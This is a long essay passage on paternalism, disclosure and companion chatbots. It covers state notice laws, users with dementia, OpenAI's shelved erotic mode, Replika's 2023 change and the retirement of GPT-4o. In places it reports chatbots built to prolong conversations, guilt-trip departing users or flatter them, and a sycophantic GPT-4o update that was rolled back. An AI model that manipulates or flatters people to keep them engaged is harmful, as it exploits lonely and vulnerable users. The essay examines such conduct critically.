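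Six messages with a campaign chatbot are too few for anyone to become dependent on it, so the experiment can't show how reminders affect a long attachment. It also doesn't show that labels never matter. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when a label revealed that the reply came from an AI, which they hadn't known.

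In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in everyday use by giving 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flagged problems in each reply, including flattery and claims to have human feelings. After two weeks, nearly all of them said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots, though one participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The study was small and short, and the warnings covered fourteen kinds of problem, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

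Some evidence, however, suggests that reminders might reduce a chatbot's effects on users' social lives if they make it seem less human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks, some of whom chatted with Replika. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their social lives. But the people who humanised it most also tended to want company most, which may explain the difference, and some of the effects may have been welcome.

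Nobody seems to have run a trial that would settle the question by giving reminders to a random half of companion users for several months and comparing how attached, distressed and sociable each group became. The state laws that start in 2027 will allow a cruder test if companies show reminders only where they must. Researchers could then compare users in those states with users elsewhere, before and after the laws start.

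### The record of mandatory disclosure

Lawmakers have required disclosures for decades, on everything from mortgages to surgery. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that these requirements usually fail. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and people have to read them, understand them and use them in a decision. A failure at any step defeats the purpose. People also see so many disclosures that they come to ignore most of them.

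Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples are long documents about unfamiliar decisions. A chatbot notice is short enough for anyone to follow, but it contains too little. Their political argument fits chatbot notices better. They think lawmakers overuse disclosure because it looks cheap and offends nobody, which makes it an easy substitute for rules that might work. Oduro makes a similar complaint about companion chatbot laws, which rely on notices and put few limits on how companies design chatbots for adults.

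George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman are more hopeful in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014). They agree that people have limited attention and often avoid unwelcome information. But they find that disclosure can work by changing what companies do, because a company that has to publish an embarrassing fact may fix the problem even if few customers read about it. Publishing how often a chatbot guilt-trips users who say goodbye would give the company a problem to fix, which a reminder that the chatbot is not human does not.

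California's law has one requirement of this kind. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from the reports. The number will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that many users are in distress or that the company is good at noticing distress.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman discuss evidence that advisers who admit to a conflict of interest sometimes give more biased advice, as if the admission had excused them. A company might similarly feel freer to let its chatbot say "I missed you" if it displays a banner above the message stating that the chatbot is not human.

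### A user who already knows

Suppose Nadia, a nurse who works nights, talks to a companion chatbot called Tom after every shift. She created him and accepted the company's terms. She is attached to him and misses him when she is away. Like Ayrin with Leo, she already knows that he is software, so she would learn nothing from New York's notice.

Nadia could be wrong about other things. She may think she talks to Tom for an hour after work when it is closer to three. She may assume that nobody at the company can read their conversations. When Tom asks her to stay a little longer, she may think he is responding to something she said, although the company has told him to ask everyone. And she may expect him to be the same next year. Learning that she was wrong about any of these could lead her to decide to see Tom less, tell him less or rely on him less.

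Information won't make her friends available at seven in the morning or stop her finding Tom funny. If she has already tried several times to cut down, more information probably won't help her do it, and a daily limit she sets in advance would be more useful.

She accepted the terms before she knew Tom, when she had little reason to care whether the company could change him. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, permission covers only what the person understood themselves to be permitting, so accepting the terms at sign-up doesn't cover everything that happens later.

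If Nadia learns all of this and carries on as before, the disclosure hasn't failed, because her choice is now better informed.

### Users with dementia

Some people with dementia can read a reminder that the chatbot is not human and still not understand it. In a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s "Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions," a fellow of the Gerontological Society of America argues that informed consent becomes meaningless when a person can't understand that they are interacting with an AI.

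California's test works badly for these users. If a chatbot wouldn't mislead a reasonable person, the company doesn't have to tell the adults it does mislead that it isn't human. New York requires a notice for every user, but someone with severe memory loss may forget it within minutes, and each reminder could upset them as if they were hearing it for the first time. Families already face this problem when deciding whether to tell a woman with dementia again that her husband is dead.

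Soft paternalism clearly allows others to intervene here because the choice isn't informed, but it doesn't settle what they should do. The letter mentions studies in which PARO, a robotic seal for hospitals and nursing homes, eased anxiety and depression in patients with dementia and often reduced their need for medication. Taking such comfort away on principle would be cruel. But a patient who strokes a robot seal is under a milder illusion than one who believes her daughter is on the phone.

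The person's own earlier wishes are probably the best guide. In a study the letter cites, 69% of older adults were uncomfortable with the idea of being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. But someone can be uncomfortable with the idea without refusing the comfort it might bring, so a relative or carer who knows the person should still judge the individual case. The company can at least make sure that its companion never claims to be human or poses as a member of the family. Dementia varies from person to person and from hour to hour, and somebody in the early stages may understand the notice well, so a diagnosis alone shouldn't take the decision away from them.

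### What would be worth telling people

A warning about dependence would tell most users more than a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Oduro recommends that companies disclose mental health risks and the signs that a user is becoming dependent. A New York bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *NY A09317* (2025), would require a prominent warning about psychological risks, though it had only reached committee in January 2026. An honest warning would have to make clear how little researchers know, and might state that heavy users tend to be lonelier but nobody is sure why. Many people will also assume, like Sunstein's smokers, that the warning applies to others and not to them.

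Unlike a repeated banner, a monthly summary of personal usage would contain something new each time. It could show Nadia that she spent 70 hours with Tom, up from 30 in the spring, and that most of those hours were when she would normally be asleep. The company can compile this without analysing what she said. Nobody has shown that such a summary would change how people use companions.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests telling users what the chatbot is designed to do. If a company has instructed a companion chatbot to prolong conversations, users should know. The company would do better still to delete the instruction, and might well do so if forced to publish it. Regulators would need some way to check these disclosures, since the company could describe the chatbot's purpose misleadingly.

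Researchers disagree about when to give these reminders. Oduro wants disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering whether to limit periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may hurt most at those moments. Until someone tests the timing, it seems safer to put general information in the sign-up process and the monthly summary, and to respond to distress by offering the user a crisis line or another person to talk to. A chatbot should still answer truthfully whenever a user asks what it is.

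Users should also learn at the start that the company may change or retire the persona, so they can decide how much to rely on it before they become attached. Frei and Sparzynski note that updates to a companion's personality can feel like losing a friend. The notice should state how much warning users will get and whether they can save their conversations, because a bare statement that anything may change at any time protects the company more than the user.

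## The erotic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025, OpenAI promised an erotic version of ChatGPT to the adults who had asked for one. Five months later, it put the plan on hold indefinitely. These adults knew what they wanted and knew that ChatGPT isn't human, so of the cases so far, this one comes closest to hard paternalism, though OpenAI had other reasons too.

### From the promise to the shelving

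In February 2025, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in some contexts. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism". ChatGPT often still refused to write it. *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* (Wilkins) quotes a user who complained that the filters had eased and then tightened again, contrary to the written policy.

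That September, in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) explained the principle "Treat our adult users like adults" as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For example, ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but an adult who asked for flirting should get it. This sounds like Mill's harm principle, but Altman didn't specify whether harm to the user counts. If it does, the principle allows the paternalism that the slogan seems to reject.

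On 14 October, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the limits. After an outcry, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films. In August, however, he had given a "sexbot avatar" as an example of a product that might bring growth but would conflict with OpenAI's mission, according to *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025).

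Hours before the October post, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts, mostly from psychology, psychiatry and research on how people use technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that they advise the company, which remains responsible for its decisions. When OpenAI briefed them on the erotic mode in January 2026, all of them objected, though the company had already told them that it would go ahead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they argued that the mode could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to use it. One of them mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

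OpenAI missed its December launch date after Altman told staff to focus on improving the main product. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch again, and a spokesperson told Axios that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports. On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold with no new date. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

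*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that the restrictions still applied and that OpenAI had neither set a date for launching the mode nor cancelled the idea. There is no sign that OpenAI had launched it by early December.

### Which reasons were paternalistic

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the fullest account of the objections. The table also draws on The Decoder's list of risks that staff had raised and on OpenAI's statements.

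| Reported reason | Who raised it | Whom a refusal protects | Paternalistic towards adult users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Advisers, staff | Adult users | Yes |
| Compulsive use, ever more extreme content, less contact with real partners and friends | Staff | Adult users | Yes |
| Suicide after intense attachment | One adviser | Vulnerable users | Yes, soft if the user is in crisis |
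| Access by minors | Advisers, staff | Minors | No |
| Failure to block scenes of incest, bestiality, child abuse or coercion | Staff | OpenAI, third parties, users who did not ask for such scenes | Mostly no |
| Poor fit with OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity | Staff | Unclear | Possibly |
| Large risk to reputation for a small profit | Investors | OpenAI | No |
| More urgent work on the main product | OpenAI | OpenAI, other users | No |

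The worry about minors was serious, since OpenAI's age-prediction system at one stage misclassified about 12% of them as adults. Withholding the feature for that reason restricts adults in order to protect children, so it isn't paternalism towards the adults.

The same reasoning covers part of the worry about suicide. Altman said OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. Withholding erotica from someone in a crisis is soft paternalism if the crisis has undermined their judgment. If OpenAI can't reliably recognise a crisis, it might refuse everyone to protect the people it would miss. A clear-headed adult would then lose the feature for other people's benefit. This would be hard paternalism only if the refusal were meant to protect her from her own choice.

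This concern was probably not enough to stop the project. OpenAI heard its advisers' unanimous objection in January and kept going. According to The Next Web, the investors may have been decisive, and the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz calls the shelving "simply a pure business decision" in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, which fits a general retreat from risky consumer products. The reasons for launching had been mixed too, since Altman had suggested that erotica would bring growth and revenue.

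Still, OpenAI's public reason was mainly the paternalistic one. The company has also tied its eventual decision to research on attachment. If the technical problems were solved and the research showed harm to adults, OpenAI would have to decide whether to deny them the erotic version for their own good.

### Mill, Shiffrin and Quong against refusing

Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best applies well to sexual fantasy, which many people hide even from their partners. A single rule treats all the adults who wanted the feature alike, though they may have included a novelist stuck on a love scene, a widower, a couple looking for ideas and a man avoiding his wife.

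But people can know themselves well without knowing the product. Nobody has spent ten years with an erotic chatbot that remembers every conversation, so users can't draw on their own experience or anyone else's. The advisers had no such experience either, and were extrapolating from a version of ChatGPT that mostly refused to write explicit material.

Mill has another argument, about individuality, which doesn't depend on people choosing well. He thought that people develop judgment and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. He wrote that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. Mill also wanted "different experiments of living", because people can't discover which ways of life are worthwhile unless somebody tries them. Someone secretly exploring their sexual orientation might learn a good deal from talking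 to a chatbot without risking gossip. The argument is weaker for someone whose chatbot always gives him what he asks for, since he gets little practice in judgment or self-control.

Mill also could not decide whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house or be a pimp. He thought society must tolerate gambling and fornication themselves, but people in these trades profit by encouraging what others think harmful. OpenAI would have been in a similar position if it had released the erotic version. This is a reason to examine how a company would promote an erotic chatbot, for example whether it would advertise the feature to people who had just mentioned a divorce.

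Shiffrin's objection to paternalism depends on whose business a decision is. An adult's sexual imagination is that adult's business, but what OpenAI's engineers spend their time building is OpenAI's. *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (Shiffrin, 2000) argues that courts need not be paternalistic when they refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, even though they seem to be protecting people from their own bad bargains. A community may simply be unwilling to help one person exploit another. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who says "I don't want to spend my life building this" is making a decision about her own conduct. Her objection becomes paternalistic if she says "lonely men can't be trusted with this", because she is then putting her judgment in place of theirs.

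OpenAI has made it harder for itself to rely on the first kind of reason. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it confirmed the shelving, compares AI to basic internet infrastructure. In it, the company commits to imposing rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary. A small studio can decline work it finds distasteful, but people would object if a telephone company refused to carry calls it found distasteful.

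In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as trying to improve someone's welfare because one doubts that they would manage the matter well themselves, even with the relevant information. This definition doesn't require any interference with liberty, so a company can be paternalistic by refusing to supply something. Quong thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because acting on that doubt treats adults as if they lacked the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. In Rawls's political philosophy, that capacity is part of what makes citizens free and equal.

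Quong's account explains why "treat adults like adults" appealed to so many users. They wanted the feature, but they also wanted OpenAI to stop assuming that they couldn't handle it. The account's weak point is that it moves from doubt about one decision to doubt about a person's general capacity to make decisions. If a woman asks her brother to hide her cigarettes and he keeps hiding them after she changes her mind, he doubts her judgment about smoking, but he may still trust her to run her life. Quong also wrote mainly about states, and customers don't have the same claim to equal standing against a company that citizens have against a state.

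### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly, the philosopher who has defended hard paternalism most directly, starts from the psychology that Sunstein uses to defend nudges. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably choose badly by their own standards. They give too much weight to the present, expect to escape risks they know about, and keep habits they want to drop. Learning about these errors doesn't stop people from making them. She thinks a government should sometimes remove an option when a nudge isn't enough.

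She also answers the charge of disrespect by arguing that everyone makes these errors, including legislators, so a law against cigarettes doesn't imply that smokers are inferior. This argument is less convincing when a company restricts its customers while keeping control of the rule.

Conly would permit coercion only under four conditions, and she does not want governments to choose people's aims for them. Her main example is cigarettes, which she would ban. Erotica on ChatGPT meets the conditions much less clearly than cigarettes do.

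| Condition | A ban on cigarettes | Refusing erotica on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The activity defeats the person's own long-term aims | Smokers generally want to live long and stay healthy, and many want to quit | Perhaps for some users, but nobody knows how many |
| Coercion works | A ban would make cigarettes much harder to get | Users can switch to another chatbot |
| The benefits exceed the costs | Many years of life against a lost pleasure | The benefit is unknown, and so is the cost |
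| No gentler measure would do as well | Many people still smoke despite warnings and taxes | OpenAI has not tried the alternatives |

A man who hopes to marry but stops going on dates and spends every evening with an erotic chatbot is choosing badly by his own standards, and Conly's argument applies well to him. It doesn't apply to a contented widow who has no wish to remarry and enjoys an hour with the chatbot before bed, because stopping her would frustrate one of her aims without advancing any other.

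The available evidence doesn't show which of them is more typical. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots found no measurable effect of warmth on psychological health, and it didn't test erotica. The Next Web counts at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, but ChatGPT had no erotic mode at the time, so they don't show that one would add to the danger. O'Brien describes a lawsuit alleging a sexual relationship between a Character.AI chatbot and a 14-year-old boy who later killed himself. That case is a strong argument for keeping children out, but it provides little evidence about adults.

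A few deaths would outweigh a great deal of pleasure, as a defender of the refusal could point out, and would justify withdrawing the feature if they followed. But the risk comes from intense attachment, which a company can limit without banning sex. It could let ChatGPT write explicit short stories, or the novelist's love scene, but not play a devoted lover who remembers the user from night to night. The advisers' warning about dependence has little force against a story that ends after a few pages, although the staff's worry about compulsive use might still apply to someone who asked for dozens of them.

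OpenAI had already planned to limit the mode to text, without explicit images, voice or video. A company spokesperson said it would be able to produce smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. This limit would do less to address attachment, since people also grow attached to chatbots through text. A feature OpenAI announced in February 2026 addresses attachment more directly by letting adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It isn't paternalistic, because adults choose whether to use it.

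On present evidence, Conly's conditions therefore don't support refusing erotica to every adult, but they do support the research OpenAI promised, if it measures whether users fall short of their own aims. Adults can accept an uncertain risk, as volunteers in drug trials do, so OpenAI could run a small opt-in study of the feature without waiting for certainty. OpenAI has given no date for ending the delay and no standard of proof, so without such a study the delay could continue indefinitely.

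### Concern for users or distaste

Some people would object to sex with a chatbot even if it left everyone happier. This moral objection is easy to mistake for concern about users' welfare. The advisers' phrase "unhealthy emotional dependency" combines a prediction that people will come to rely on the chatbot with a judgment that such reliance is bad. Psychologists have expertise in making the prediction, but less authority to judge how much of their life a person may reasonably devote to a fantasy.

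A good long-term study that found no harm would answer only some of the objections. An adviser worried about loneliness should then withdraw the objection, but somebody who finds erotic chatbots degrading would not. The employees who doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission could belong to either group, because people disagree about whether pleasure counts as a benefit to humanity.

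OpenAI's restrictions should also be consistent. If attachment is the problem, a chatbot that acts as a devoted friend raises it too. Agarwal and colleagues found reports of disrupted lives among users whose chatbots acted as coaches or guardians, with no romance involved. A company that forbids only erotic companions therefore needs some reason to think that sex makes matters worse. Sexual reward could strengthen a habit, and the staff's worry about increasingly extreme content is plausible, but OpenAI has not published evidence that sex makes matters worse. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and ChatGPT is supposed to help without asking for an ethical justification. If OpenAI will respect a user's choice to sell a product that would kill some customers, it can hardly refuse to write a love scene on the general ground that it avoids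 helping with harmful pleasures.

Mill rejected disgust as a ground for coercion. He thought that one person's offence at another's opinion was no more comparable to the other's own feeling for it than a thief's wish to take a purse is to the owner's wish to keep it. But OpenAI is a company, not a legislature, and it could have declined to offer erotica on moral grounds and said so. It had already declared that it was not the moral police, however, so it could not easily give that reason later, even if some of its staff held it.

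Someone might also object to sex with machines out of fear that users who get used to a partner that never refuses will treat human partners worse. Mill would take such harm to others seriously, but the claim needs evidence, like any other claim about harm.

### When rivals will supply it

Adults who want a sexual chatbot have many options. Elon Musk's company xAI offers Ani, a highly sexualised anime character, through its chatbot Grok. Replika and Character.AI compete for users who want companionship. Zilan Qian, a researcher at Oxford, estimated in October 2025 that chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding had about 29 million active users, not counting people who use ordinary chatbots that way.

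For most adults, OpenAI's refusal therefore costs little. It costs more for someone like Ayrin, who can't take Leo with her to a rival.

The same alternatives also weaken the protection. Suppose that 1,000 adults would use an erotic ChatGPT if OpenAI offered it. If a rival's chatbot is twice as likely to harm them, OpenAI's refusal reduces harm only if fewer than 500 of them switch to the rival. If it is four times as likely, the refusal reduces harm only if fewer than 250 switch.

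Nobody knows how many people would go elsewhere for an erotic chatbot if OpenAI refused to offer one. Axios put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in March 2026, and many people who would try a new setting in an app they already use would never install a companion app. OpenAI's refusal could work quite well for them. But the people most determined to find an erotic chatbot will probably switch, and they may include those most likely to become dependent on one.

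It is also unclear how much riskier the rivals are. People used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children, and TechSpot links that scandal to the worries of OpenAI's investors. The scandal suggests that xAI was careless, but the victims were the people in the pictures, so it doesn't show that talking to Ani harms users more than talking to an erotic ChatGPT would. Nomi, another companion company, says its chatbots are strictly for adults. Its founder told O'Brien that the company wasn't monitoring conversations to find out how many were erotic. Users may value that privacy, but a company that doesn't look at conversations at all will also miss a user in crisis.

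"Somebody else would sell it anyway" is usually a poor excuse for selling something harmful. An employee who doesn't want to build a sexual companion has the same reason to refuse whether or not Grok exists. But when a company refuses in order to protect its users, its reason depends on the results, including what happens to the people who leave. OpenAI would have to follow some of them to Grok and Nomi in its research on attachment to find out whether refusing them had done any good.

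## Taking away a companion: Replika in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2026

OpenAI never launched its erotic mode, so nobody depended on it. The companion app Replika removed a similar feature that people had used for years.

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, for users everywhere. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that Luka gave no warning, and that chatbots that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

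Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who had spent three years with a Replika called Lily Rose and "married" her in the app. One day she started rebuffing him. Other users wrote on Reddit about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On 24 March, Luka let users switch back to the old version, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" for many users, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

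At most, part of this was paternalism towards adults. The Italian authority was protecting minors and privacy, and Luka was under threat of a fine. The Decoder's *replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* does report Kuyda saying that Luka could not yet make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone", and "everyone" may include adults. But Luka then gave the feature back to the people who had been using it, so either their welfare was not its main reason for removing it or it had concluded that losing it hurt them more. The cut-off date did not screen out minors who had already joined. That depended on the age checks, which the Italian authority still considered deficient when it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, according to the European Data Protection Board's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*.

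### Why it felt like losing someone

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 in total (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal probably caused the upset. It is less clear how much it damaged anyone's mental health. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, and only 34 explicitly described such problems, though nearly all of those blamed the changes to Replika.

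The researchers think users grieved because their companion seemed to have become someone else, a change the researchers call identity discontinuity. In earlier studies, people judged whether someone was still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories. A Replika that remembered everything but coldly rejected its partner could therefore seem like a stranger.

De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated how much they would mourn the old one at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The rating was lower, but still 39, when users imagined that their companion had turned cold but the company let them go back to the old version.

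Even an improvement can have this effect. In another experiment, some users imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and be in love with over 600 of them. They rated how much they expected to mourn at 40, compared with 14 for an unchanged companion. These were all predictions about imagined updates, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

### GPT-4o's two endings

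On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". People protested on X with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts, which found that Replika's 2023 change provoked stronger grief than the removal of GPT-4o.

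Users who regained access to GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this rerouting as part of the same dispute.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. It said newer models offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, with settings to adjust them, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said retiring it would let them concentrate on the models most people use.

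*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. The protesters' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects that most people use ChatGPT for free and could not have chosen GPT-4o. This is a fair criticism of the percentage, since the share must have been higher among people who had the choice, but it doesn't change how many people were affected.

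### When the protective motive is only suspected

OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but there were grounds to suspect it was one. In April 2025, the company had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It had also said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". Wu quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Some of the lawsuits over users' deaths concern GPT-4o, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025.

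On Dworkin's definition, retiring GPT-4o was paternalistic only if OpenAI did it for users' own good. That depends on whether OpenAI would have retired the model without any worry about attachment, and it may well have. It retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, and hardly anyone considered those dangerous companions. It also kept GPT-4o available, at least for a time, to developers building their own software on OpenAI's models, which would be odd if it thought the model too dangerous to run. However, it may have worried only about people using the ChatGPT app.

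The evidence therefore doesn't show that the retirement was paternalistic. The rerouting is a much clearer case, since OpenAI overrode the user's choice of model because the conversation was emotional. It also fits Altman's statement that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT out of concern for mental health. Switching models may be soft paternalism when the user is in acute distress, but it is harder to defend when the user is merely sad and prefers the model they chose.

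OpenAI's silence about safety reveals little about whether safety influenced its decision, since a company facing lawsuits has good reason not to call its own model dangerous. But if safety did play a part, OpenAI should have told users. A woman who hears only that few people use GPT-4o can argue about costs and numbers, but she can't argue that she doesn't need protection if she hasn't been told that protecting her was a reason. She would also want to know about any danger before trying to rebuild the model elsewhere.

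Many users still took the removal of GPT-4o as an insult. One compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Cornell, who thinks paternalism is wrong because it insults people, could say that OpenAI had insulted these users if its conduct implied that they couldn't judge for themselves. Dropping a product because few people use it doesn't imply that, but users can't tell whether that was the reason unless the company is candid.

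### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language X posts that used the #keep4o hashtag in the nine days around the August change. About 27% showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% showed practical dependence on it, for example because the poster had built a creative business around it. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that showed both.

Lai then tested whether the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights.

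| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share also making a rights-based protest |
|---|---|---|
| None or indirect | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% |

Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that people who felt coerced tended to argue about consent and fair treatment, which fits the theory of reactance.

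The evidence for this is thin. The jump to 51.6% comes from 31 posts, and all 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, run by people who cared enough to use a protest hashtag. Lai found both kinds of language by matching words and phrases, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to talking about rights. Lai describes the result as an association and warns that people may exaggerate grief for a public audience. The study compared the wording of posts and did not measure who joined the movement, yet the movement's press release cites it as proof that a person whose choice is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance.

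Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. It used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort them. A post could give two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Among posts that gave at least one, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

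In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. In 42%, they wanted continued access to GPT-4o, and in about 1%, they wanted compensation or similar redress. A company could meet the most common demand without keeping an old model running. But the sorting of posts by demand has not yet been checked. So far, one person has re-sorted 200 posts, and only by the reasons users gave.

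### Did the newer models lose their warmth?

Protesters often said the newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in March with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times on three OpenAI models, and an automated system scored every reply out of ten. The table gives the averages for the oldest and newest models.

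| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.7 | 9.3 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be due to chance. The most serious gap in recognising a crisis came in a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. But when a user asked for advice about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-4o.

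These results suggest that OpenAI could have had a good safety reason for moving people to newer models, but they don't prove it. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, rather than GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to. No human experts checked the scores, and the scoring system belongs to the first author's company.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misdiagnosed what had changed. That goes too far, because two friends can be equally kind without being interchangeable. An empathy score doesn't measure whether a model still jokes the way a user was used to, and people who said they missed GPT-4o's empathy may have meant that familiar way of joking.

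### Training models to discourage reliance

OpenAI deliberately changed how its models respond to users' emotional attachment. In October 2025, the company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be over a million people.

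OpenAI worked with clinicians to retrain GPT-5 to support users' relationships with other people. In one of its examples, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, and ChatGPT answers warmly but says it isn't there to replace the people in their life. OpenAI reported that the updated model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. It also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations had fallen by about 80% in everyday use.

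Those figures measure how well the model follows OpenAI's own standard, not whether anyone became less dependent or whether those who did were happier. A chatbot could follow the standard perfectly even if a lonely user ignored every suggestion to call a friend.

This kind of training is mild compared with removing a feature, because a user can decline a suggestion to call their sister. The training is more restrictive if an adult asks for a devoted companion and can't turn the suggestions off. For someone already attached, the new behaviour may also amount to a change of personality, which is what upset Replika's users. A company can reduce that harm by introducing the behaviour in new characters first and telling existing users before changing theirs.

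### Is withdrawing worse than never offering?

Suppose the company behind Tom, the companion that Nadia talks to after her night shifts, closes the app just as a colleague of hers is about to sign up. Both lose the option of talking to a companion there, but the colleague can find something else to do after work. Nadia also loses a routine and two years of shared jokes. She may have passed up other company because she had Tom, and she can't get those evenings back.

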